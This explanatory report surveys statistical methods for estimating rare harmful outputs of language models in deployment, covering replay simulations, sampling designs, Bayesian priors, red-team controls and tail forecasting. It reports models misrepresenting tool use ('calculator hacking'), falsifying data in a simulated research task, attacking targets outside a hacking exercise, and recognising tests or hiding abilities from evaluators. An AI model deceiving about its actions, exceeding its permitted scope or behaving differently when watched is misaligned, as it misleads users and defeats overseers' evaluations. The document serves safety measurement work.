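Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate forecast.

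To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment in the simulated environment. Because these prompts had the right distribution, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to the older prompts to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. The simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

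The function h(x) itself differed between testing and use. The team suspects this was mainly because the system that generated the test replies did not match the one that serves users. They have since fixed the mismatch.

A credible interval would not have revealed the problem. If the forecast came from 3 flagged replies in 200,000, roughly the number of conversations in the GPT-5.2 sample, the 95% Jeffreys interval would run from 0.4 to 4.0 per 100,000. With ten times as many replies and about the same share flagged, it would narrow to between 1.0 and 2.1, still far below 35.2. The interval describes how much the count would vary across repeated simulations, all of which would have used the same unfaithful environment.

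Building a realistic environment is harder for agents, which read files, send requests and change things as they work. Williams and colleagues simulated continuations of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

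### Intervals, graders and very rare harms

Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior only for single-number forecasts and did not test the coverage of its intervals. By a rough calculation from the published figures, 95% Jeffreys intervals would have contained the measured rate in only about half of the 20 categories, assuming each GPT-5.4 forecast came from about 200,000 replies. For fabricated facts, the interval would have run from about 112 to 143 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 322. Twenty related categories from one release can't give a precise estimate of coverage, but coverage of the deployment rate was clearly far below 95%. The intervals may still have been well calibrated for the rate inside the simulation.

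The comparison also can't detect errors that the grader makes both before and after release. A false-positive rate of 0.005% would add 5 flags per 100,000, more than the measured rate for extremism. The forecast and the outcome would both be too high but would still agree.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they did not try this.

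An automated audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour beyond those already being tracked. The researchers conclude that no new type was more common than about 0.003%, assuming that there were at most ten new types and that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence that the audit works, since calculator hacking is the only new misbehaviour known from the period. A replay of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

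Only developers have recent private traffic, so outside evaluators need a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On the GPT-5 models in the main study, the resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work than elsewhere. With a sample of this size, by the rule of three, a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

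### How far benchmarks are from ordinary messages

Evaluators without deployment data can at least compare the wording of their prompts with what users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. She measured similarity both by shared words and by a neural network's representation of each sentence.

| Comparison | Shared words | Neural representation |
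|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary user queries. But by two measures that compare whole distributions, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries. So agreement between the two benchmarks isn't evidence that either one represents deployment.

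The result is not surprising, because prompts on a single subject usually resemble each other more than they resemble the full range of prompts people send. It also can't supply the limit M on how badly a test undersamples any input, because a similarity score doesn't measure how often an input occurs in use or how likely it is to cause harm. Kaur adds that the comparison covers only ordinary use. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend.

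### When a model recognizes a test

Unusual wording can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real traffic and traditional tests, then asked separate copies of the model to classify them. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and, more broadly, about graders or oversight.

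| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic.

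Suppose a model behaved well whenever it would classify a conversation as a test. It would then behave well in nearly every traditional test, but those results would apply to only about 5% of real conversations. However, the detector was given a whole transcript and asked directly whether it was a test, while a model doing a task may never consider the question. The second row shows how much less often the model raised the possibility without being asked.

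Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. Other experiments altered the model's internal activity, and the effects differed between models in size and even direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that such thoughts had little causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models.

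Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared measures of awareness and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. The effect of awareness may also depend on the kind of test. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models are more likely to comply with a request when they frame it as a test of their capabilities. Recognizing a test could therefore raise a measured harm rate as well as lower it.

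Newer models mention being tested more often, even in replayed conversations. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol, so stated awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement.

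Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results for Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives a Jeffreys interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. If Astra recognized the test in half of the 10,000 runs and falsified data in none of those, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%. Even that could be too low, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model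 seemed to recognize the test.

The UK AI Security Institute was concerned instead that its tests might overstate the harm rate. In its simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the 12% rate overestimates how often it would attack in real use.

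## Designs that restore a trustworthy estimate

An evaluator can get a trustworthy estimate of the harm rate in deployment by choosing at least some of the prompts at random, with known probabilities. When that is impossible, it helps to use tests of reference models, stated beliefs about the harm rate, or an assumption about how quickly dangerous prompts become rarer.

### A random sample of real traffic

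The simplest remedy is to draw requests at random from deployment traffic, run the model on them and count the harmful outputs. The test distribution Q then equals D, so the Jeffreys and exact intervals have their usual coverage for the deployment rate. In the earlier traffic example, 1% of requests are hazardous and lead to harm 5% of the time, while the other 99% lead to harm 0.01% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.06%. A random sample of 10,000 requests would typically produce six harmful outputs, which gives a Jeffreys interval of 0.025% to 0.124%.

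Red teaming is still the better way to find failures, but its results need to be counted separately from those of a random audit. Suppose an audit of 1,000 random requests finds no harmful outputs and a red team gets five from 100 prompts. Pooling the results gives 5 in 1,100, or 0.45%. If the red team had sent 200 prompts with the same success rate, the pooled figure for the same model would have been 0.83%. Instead of pooling the results, the developer can use the red team's discoveries to decide what the audit's grader should look for.

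The unit of sampling determines which rate the audit estimates. Williams and colleagues sample user messages, so their rates are per message, and a long conversation is more likely to enter their sample than a short one. A developer who wants to know what share of conversations contain any harm should sample whole conversations.

A random audit is of limited use for very rare harms, because an upper bound of one in a million takes about three million requests with no harmful output. Before release, the developer has only an earlier model's traffic and must replay it in an environment that may not match the real product. This kind of mismatch was the main source of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts. After release, the developer can repeat the audit on current traffic. A weekly sample of 2,995 requests with no harmful output gives an exact upper bound of 0.1% for that week's traffic,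 but the bound doesn't cover an attack that someone publishes the following week.

### Sampling hazardous requests more often

A random sample of this traffic consists almost entirely of ordinary requests, although hazardous ones cause 83% of the harm. Stratified sampling lets the evaluator test more of the hazardous requests without distorting the estimate. The evaluator divides traffic into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each stratum's rate by its share of traffic:

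θ(D) = W₁θ₁ + W₂θ₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the strata's shares of requests, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their harm rates. For example, if a random sample of 10,000 requests contains 100 hazardous ones, the Jeffreys interval for the hazardous share is about 0.8% to 1.2%.

Suppose an evaluator runs 180 trials on the hazardous stratum and gets nine harmful outputs, then runs 20 on ordinary requests and gets none. The Jeffreys mean for the hazardous stratum is 9.5/181, or 5.2%, and multiplying by its 1% share gives 0.05 percentage points. The mean for the ordinary stratum is 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and multiplying by its 99% share gives 2.4 points. The total is 2.4%, about 40 times the true rate, and nearly all of it comes from the half-failure that the prior adds to the ordinary stratum. A uniform prior would give 4.6%, and Kerman's Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior would give 1.6%.

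The next table compares this design with two others that also use 200 trials and shows a typical result for each on this traffic. For the stratified designs, the upper bound combines a 97.5% exact bound from each stratum, which keeps the total chance of error at or below 5%.

| Trials | Harmful outputs | Jeffreys mean | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 hazardous, 20 ordinary | 9 and 0 | 2.4% | 16.8% |
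| 20 hazardous, 180 ordinary | 1 and 0 | 0.34% | 2.3% |
| 200 at random from all traffic | 0 | 0.25% | 1.5% |

With so few trials, a plain random sample gives the lowest bound. Stratification becomes worthwhile when the evaluator can also test thousands of ordinary requests. The estimate is most precise when the number of trials in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's share multiplied by its standard deviation, √(θ(1 − θ)). Here, 18% of trials go to hazardous requests and 82% to ordinary ones. With 10,000 trials, the standard error of the estimated rate is then 0.012 percentage points, half that of a plain random sample.

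Dividing the traffic more finely makes the prior matter more. If an evaluator splits traffic into 100 equal strata and runs two clean trials in each, the Jeffreys mean is 0.5/3, or 16.7%, in every stratum and therefore overall. The same 200 clean trials in a single stratum give 0.25%. Kass and Wasserman's warning about default priors in small samples applies here, because each of the 100 unknown rates is estimated from only two trials. A hierarchical model would reduce the problem by letting the strata share information.

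Importance weighting avoids the prior. The evaluator multiplies each harmful output by the prompt's importance weight, D(x)/Q(x), and divides the total by the number of trials:

estimate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the deployment rate, because sampling from Q multiplies each term by Q(x), which cancels the denominator. In the example, hazardous prompts make up 1% of traffic and 90% of the test, so each has a weight of 1/90. Ordinary prompts have a weight of 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. The nine harmful outputs add up to 0.1, and dividing by 200 gives an estimate of 0.05%.

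That is close to the true 0.06%, but a single harmful output from an ordinary request would count as much as 891 from hazardous ones and raise the estimate to 5%. This happens in about 0.2% of tests. In the rest, the estimate omits harm from ordinary requests. The two errors cancel on average, but an evaluator runs only one test and can't tell from a typical result that anything is missing. In *Comment*, a contribution to a debate about missing data, Robins (2008) warns that estimates can be markedly skewed and highly variable when the weights vary a lot.

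The weights are also harder to trust when the evaluator must estimate them afterwards, for example by training a classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary traffic. If a prompt's true chance of selection is 0.2% and the classifier estimates 0.1%, the prompt gets twice the weight it should. The *Rejoinder* (2008) in the same debate recommends modelling the selection probabilities when much of the data is missing, but doubts that estimated probabilities must always be used as weights.

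### Importance sampling for very rare failures

Recent work uses importance sampling to reach failures that ordinary sampling would almost never find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate h(x), the chance that one particular prompt leads to a harmful output. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and multiply each harmful answer by

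(probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each appearance of that answer in the unsafe version's output counts as a thousandth of a failure.

With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful answer only 5% of the time. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with brute-force sampling of 10,000 answers per prompt and found that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy. They left out prompts with no harmful answer in the 10,000, so the comparison doesn't verify their smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

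The unsafe version must be able to give every answer the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the two models' word probabilities or by letting the original finish answers the unsafe version has started. If the unsafe version still gives certain kinds of harmful answers too rarely, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high, as with the 20 ordinary requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have.

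A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the harm rate on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, a different wording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer therefore still needs a random sample of prompts to estimate the harm rate in deployment.

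*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the prompts. The method starts with a uniform distribution over a set of test questions, learns which regions cause errors, and samples more heavily from them. For models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. The method works because the evaluator defined the original distribution and so can calculate every weight.

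*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for models that an evaluator can only query. The evaluator starts with random prompts, keeps a fixed share of them, the ones with the worst outputs, and generates variations whose outputs are at least that bad. The evaluator then repeats the process with a higher severity threshold. If the evaluator keeps the worst 10% twice and 30 of the next 100 prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

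They tested it on excessively long and repetitive outputs, with as few as 200 evaluations per model. However, their random prompts are sequences of word fragments that they generate from another model's internal representation of its vocabulary. They describe the resulting probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often such outputs occur in deployment. More efficient sampling reduces the number of trials needed, but the evaluator must still know the deployment distribution.

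### Whether a Bayesian can ignore how prompts were chosen

Importance weighting uses the probability that each prompt entered the test, but a standard Bayesian analysis often leaves that probability out. The statistician Donald Rubin gave conditions in 1976 under which this is legitimate. Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, states them as two requirements:

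- Among prompts with the same recorded features, the chance of selection does not depend on the outcome.
- The prior treats the unknowns that determine the outcomes as independent of the unknowns that determine selection.

If both hold, the selection process is "ignorable", because it cancels out of the posterior for the outcomes.

A bare count of red-team failures doesn't meet the first requirement. It records no prompt features, so it would meet the requirement only if selection were unrelated to harm across all prompts. In the stratified example, the bare count is 9 in 200 and the Jeffreys mean is 4.7%, nearly 80 times the true rate. Adding one feature, whether the request is hazardous, is enough if the evaluator chose prompts at random within each stratum. If red-teamers also favoured some prompts because of their tone or language, those features must be in the statistical model too.

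The second requirement becomes a problem when there are enough features. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example in 1997. In red-teaming terms, suppose a developer has a large random sample of n conversations, each with so many features that no two are alike. A tester runs conversation x with a known probability π(x), which is never below some minimum, such as 10%. The tester sees outcomes only for the conversations that were run, but wants the average harm rate over all n conversations.

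The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each harmful output by one over its selection probability:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (harmful outputs) 1/π(x)

A failure that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten failures, to represent itself and nine similar conversations that the tester probably skipped. The estimate is right on average, whatever the pattern of harm. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) notes that a tester who knows the selection probabilities can also construct a valid confidence interval.

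If a Bayesian uses independent priors, π does not affect the inference about harm rates. The probability of the data is a product of one factor that contains π and another that contains the harm rates, and the first is a constant because π is known. The evaluator must then infer the harm rates of untested conversations from tested ones that are all different, so the answer depends heavily on how similar the conversations' harm rates are under the prior.

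Suppose half of all conversations have a 90% chance of selection and a harm rate of 10%, while the other half have a 10% chance of selection and never lead to harm. The true average is 5%, but 9% of the tested conversations lead to harm. A prior that treats every conversation's rate as a draw from one common distribution, unrelated to π, gives an estimate near 9% however large the sample, while the weighted estimate converges to 5%.

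Robins and Ritov's result is more general. A method is uniformly consistent if one sufficiently large sample size guarantees a small error for every possible pattern of harm and selection. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that no method can be uniformly consistent when π is unknown. A method that obeys the likelihood principle gives the same answer whether or not π is known, so it can't be uniformly consistent even when π is known.

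Bayesians can object to that standard because the proof constructs a new worst case for each sample size, with patterns so fine that two observations almost never fall in the same small region. Real traffic does not become more complicated when a developer tests more of it. The argument has lasted for decades. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) cites a 2007 paper on Bayesian estimators for the Robins–Ritov problem and a 2010 paper on whether Bayesian inferences are really weak in a version of that problem.

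Linero gives a reason that Bayesians should reject the independent priors themselves. As in the earlier comparison of test and deployment rates, the selection bias (the harm rate among tested conversations minus the overall rate) depends on the covariance between h(x) and π(x). In the example the bias is four percentage points. If the evaluator gives h and π independent priors that involve many features, h and π will almost always be nearly uncorrelated, just as two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The evaluator therefore starts with a strong belief that there is almost no selection bias. In one of Linero's regression models, going from 10 features to 1,000 makes the prior for the bias ten times narrower, although recording more features shouldn't change anyone's opinion about how testers chose the prompts. The estimate in that model remains biased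 even as the sample grows, if the number of features grows in proportion to it.

The independence assumption is especially implausible in red teaming, because testers select prompts they expect the model to fail on. Linero's remedies include adding the selection probability as a feature in the model of the outcomes. In the example, the evaluator would estimate separate rates for conversations with 90% and 10% selection probabilities, get about 10% and 0%, and average them to 5%. The Bayesian and weighted estimates agree once both use the selection probabilities. A red team that wrote its own prompts and doesn't know how likely it was to test any given request can't compute either estimate.

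### Trying the red team on models with known abilities

An evaluator who can't calculate selection probabilities can still find out how well the red team detects danger by running campaigns against reference models, as described earlier. A reference model that is known to be dangerous serves as a positive control. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur measures the evidence from one clean campaign in bits:

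κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean campaign lowers the odds by a factor of 9, or about 3.2 bits. Two clean, independent campaigns lower them by a factor of 81, and three by a factor of 729.

The Jeffreys prior is useful here because a team can repeat whole campaigns and count the successes. Suppose a team succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against a dangerous reference model and in one of ten against an acceptable one. The Jeffreys intervals for the success rates are 61.9% to 98.9% for the dangerous model (q₁) and 1.1% to 38.1% for the acceptable one (q₀). A clean campaign then provides between 0.7 bits of evidence, at the least favourable ends of both intervals, and 6.5 bits, at the most favourable ends. These correspond to changing the odds by a factor of 1.6 and a factor of 90,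 so even 20 control campaigns leave the value of a clean result very uncertain.

Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate than q₁ because it requires an acceptable model. A developer can create a dangerous reference model by removing a model's safeguards or training it to have the capability, but showing that another model is acceptable requires solving the original problem. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is at most 30%, each clean campaign provides at least 2.8 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

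When q₁ is high and q₀ is low, errors in q₁ matter more. Lowering q₀ from 10% to zero raises κ only from 3.2 bits to 3.3, but lowering q₁ from 90% to 80% reduces it to 2.2. The reference model should therefore be about as hard to break as a dangerous version of the new model would be. A reference with no safety training is probably much easier to break, which would make the estimate of q₁ too high.

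Campaigns also stop being independent if the model recognizes that it is being tested and hides its ability every time. Kaur points out that this limits how much evidence any number of campaigns can provide. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of hiding its ability throughout, and otherwise each campaign exposes it 90% of the time. With q₀ still at 10%, one clean campaign lowers the odds of danger by a factor of 3.2, two by 3.9, and three by only 3.6. The factor falls at three because an acceptable model is increasingly likely to have failed at least once, while a model that always hides its ability still passes.

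Positive controls help distinguish a dangerous model from an acceptable one, but they don't estimate the rate of harm in deployment. They suit capabilities for which a single success matters, such as help with building a biological weapon. For common harms, a random audit is more useful to the developer because it estimates that rate directly.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

A random audit often finds no failures, and then the estimate depends on the prior. Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and colleagues, who study the reliability of safety-critical software, have worked on conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids choosing a single prior. The evaluator states only a few beliefs about the failure rate and considers every prior consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the result as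 the lowest posterior confidence that any of these priors gives to a claim about the rate.

Suppose a developer is 50% sure, before testing, that a model's harm rate is at most 0.1%. The developer wants to claim that the rate is at most 1%, and will not assume anything else about it. Let α be the initial 50%, ε the 0.1% and b the 1%. To find the worst prior after a clean test, consider the two parts of the probability separately:

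- The α that must lie at or below ε does least for the claim if it all sits at ε, because lower rates would make a clean test more likely.
- The remaining 1 − α does most damage just above b. There the claim is false, but a clean test is as likely as it can be when the claim is false.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence after n clean trials:

α(1 − ε)ⁿ / [α(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − α)(1 − b)ⁿ]

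After 20 clean trials, this is 54.5%, barely higher than the initial 50%. After 300, it is 93.8%. It reaches 95% after 326 clean trials, compared with 299 for the exact method and about 190 for the Jeffreys method.

A developer who began 90% sure would need 83 trials, and one who began 10% sure would need 569. The Jeffreys prior gives a 2.0% chance that the rate is at most 0.1%. If that were the only stated belief, the conservative method would need about 755 clean trials. The Jeffreys method needs far fewer because it puts most of the remaining probability on rates well above 1%, which clean trials quickly rule out.

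The developer's stated beliefs need to include a rate lower than the one in the claim. Suppose the developer is 50% sure the rate is at most 1% and says nothing about lower rates. The worst prior puts half its probability at 1% and half just above it. Clean trials can't separate two almost equal rates, so the lowest confidence stays at 50% even after a million of them.

At the other extreme, a developer might claim some chance that the model never fails. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, discuss a prior of this kind that Jeffreys proposed for testing scientific laws. It is not the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. In one version it puts a 25% probability on never failing, 25% on always failing, and spreads the rest evenly. After n clean trials, the probability that the model will never fail is

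(n + 1)/(n + 3)

After 20 clean trials, the probability that the model is perfect is already 91%, which would be absurd for a language model. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the same 25% prior belief in a perfect model gives only 29% confidence that the harm rate is at most 1%, a much weaker claim. Most of the 91% therefore comes from how Jeffreys's prior spreads the rest of its probability.

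Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, uses a version of the method to derive the lowest probability that software will operate without failure in the future. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the method's assumption that tests are independent.

The calculation is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the evaluator did not specify. The 93.8% figure has no good basis if the developer's 50% belief has none. The test requests must also come from the deployment distribution, or the result applies only to the test rate. But a regulator can more easily challenge a single statement, such as "we were 50% sure that the rate was below 0.1%", than the exact shape of a Beta distribution.

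### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test discards information if it records only that each output was harmless. Two prompts may both have led to refusals even though one had a one in 100 chance of producing harm and the other one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast how likely the worst prompts in a much larger deployment are to produce harm.

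They begin by estimating p, the probability that a prompt leads to a particular harmful output, for every prompt in a test. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, with ψ on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above that score on the other. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples.

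For example, suppose the most dangerous one in 100 prompts have a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous one in 1,000 have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, it shrinks by the same factor each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The forecast minimum p is then about 0.2% for the worst one in 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst one in 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst one in a million.

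Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest value of p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest value among 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

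Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test with repeated sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The highest p is not a harm rate, so Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in a deployment by combining the measured values of p for ordinary prompts with the extrapolated values for rare ones. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The researchers assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and no deployment in their experiments was more than 1,000 times larger than its test.

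Later tests have been less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

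The forecasts can be wrong for several reasons. Chance variation in the top few scores affects every model, and with ten scores it makes forecasts slightly too high on average. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. It can be much too low when the test misses a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 requests, a random test of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, and the fitted line then describes only the other prompts. A deployment of 50,000 requests will almost certainly contain dozens of the dangerous kind.

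Adding test prompts can change the forecast from too low to too high. For a similar offensive-word score, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a standard safety margin.

The method also depends on very few observations. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such estimators use only the small part of the sample that is relevant to extrapolation. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how misleading this can be. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to change the usual measure of tail heaviness for its toxicity scores by 0.28. The pilot results passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 prompts the difference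 shrank to 0.009.

Angell and colleagues had better results when they estimated the probability of harmful answers in general instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request usually appeared in both parts. This made the worst risk easier to predict than it would be for requests users have yet to make.

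Schwarzer and Niekum propose making the model more predictable by fine-tuning it to reduce the forecast's error, with a constraint that discourages it from becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts also improved the forecasts, but damaged the models so badly that most replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.
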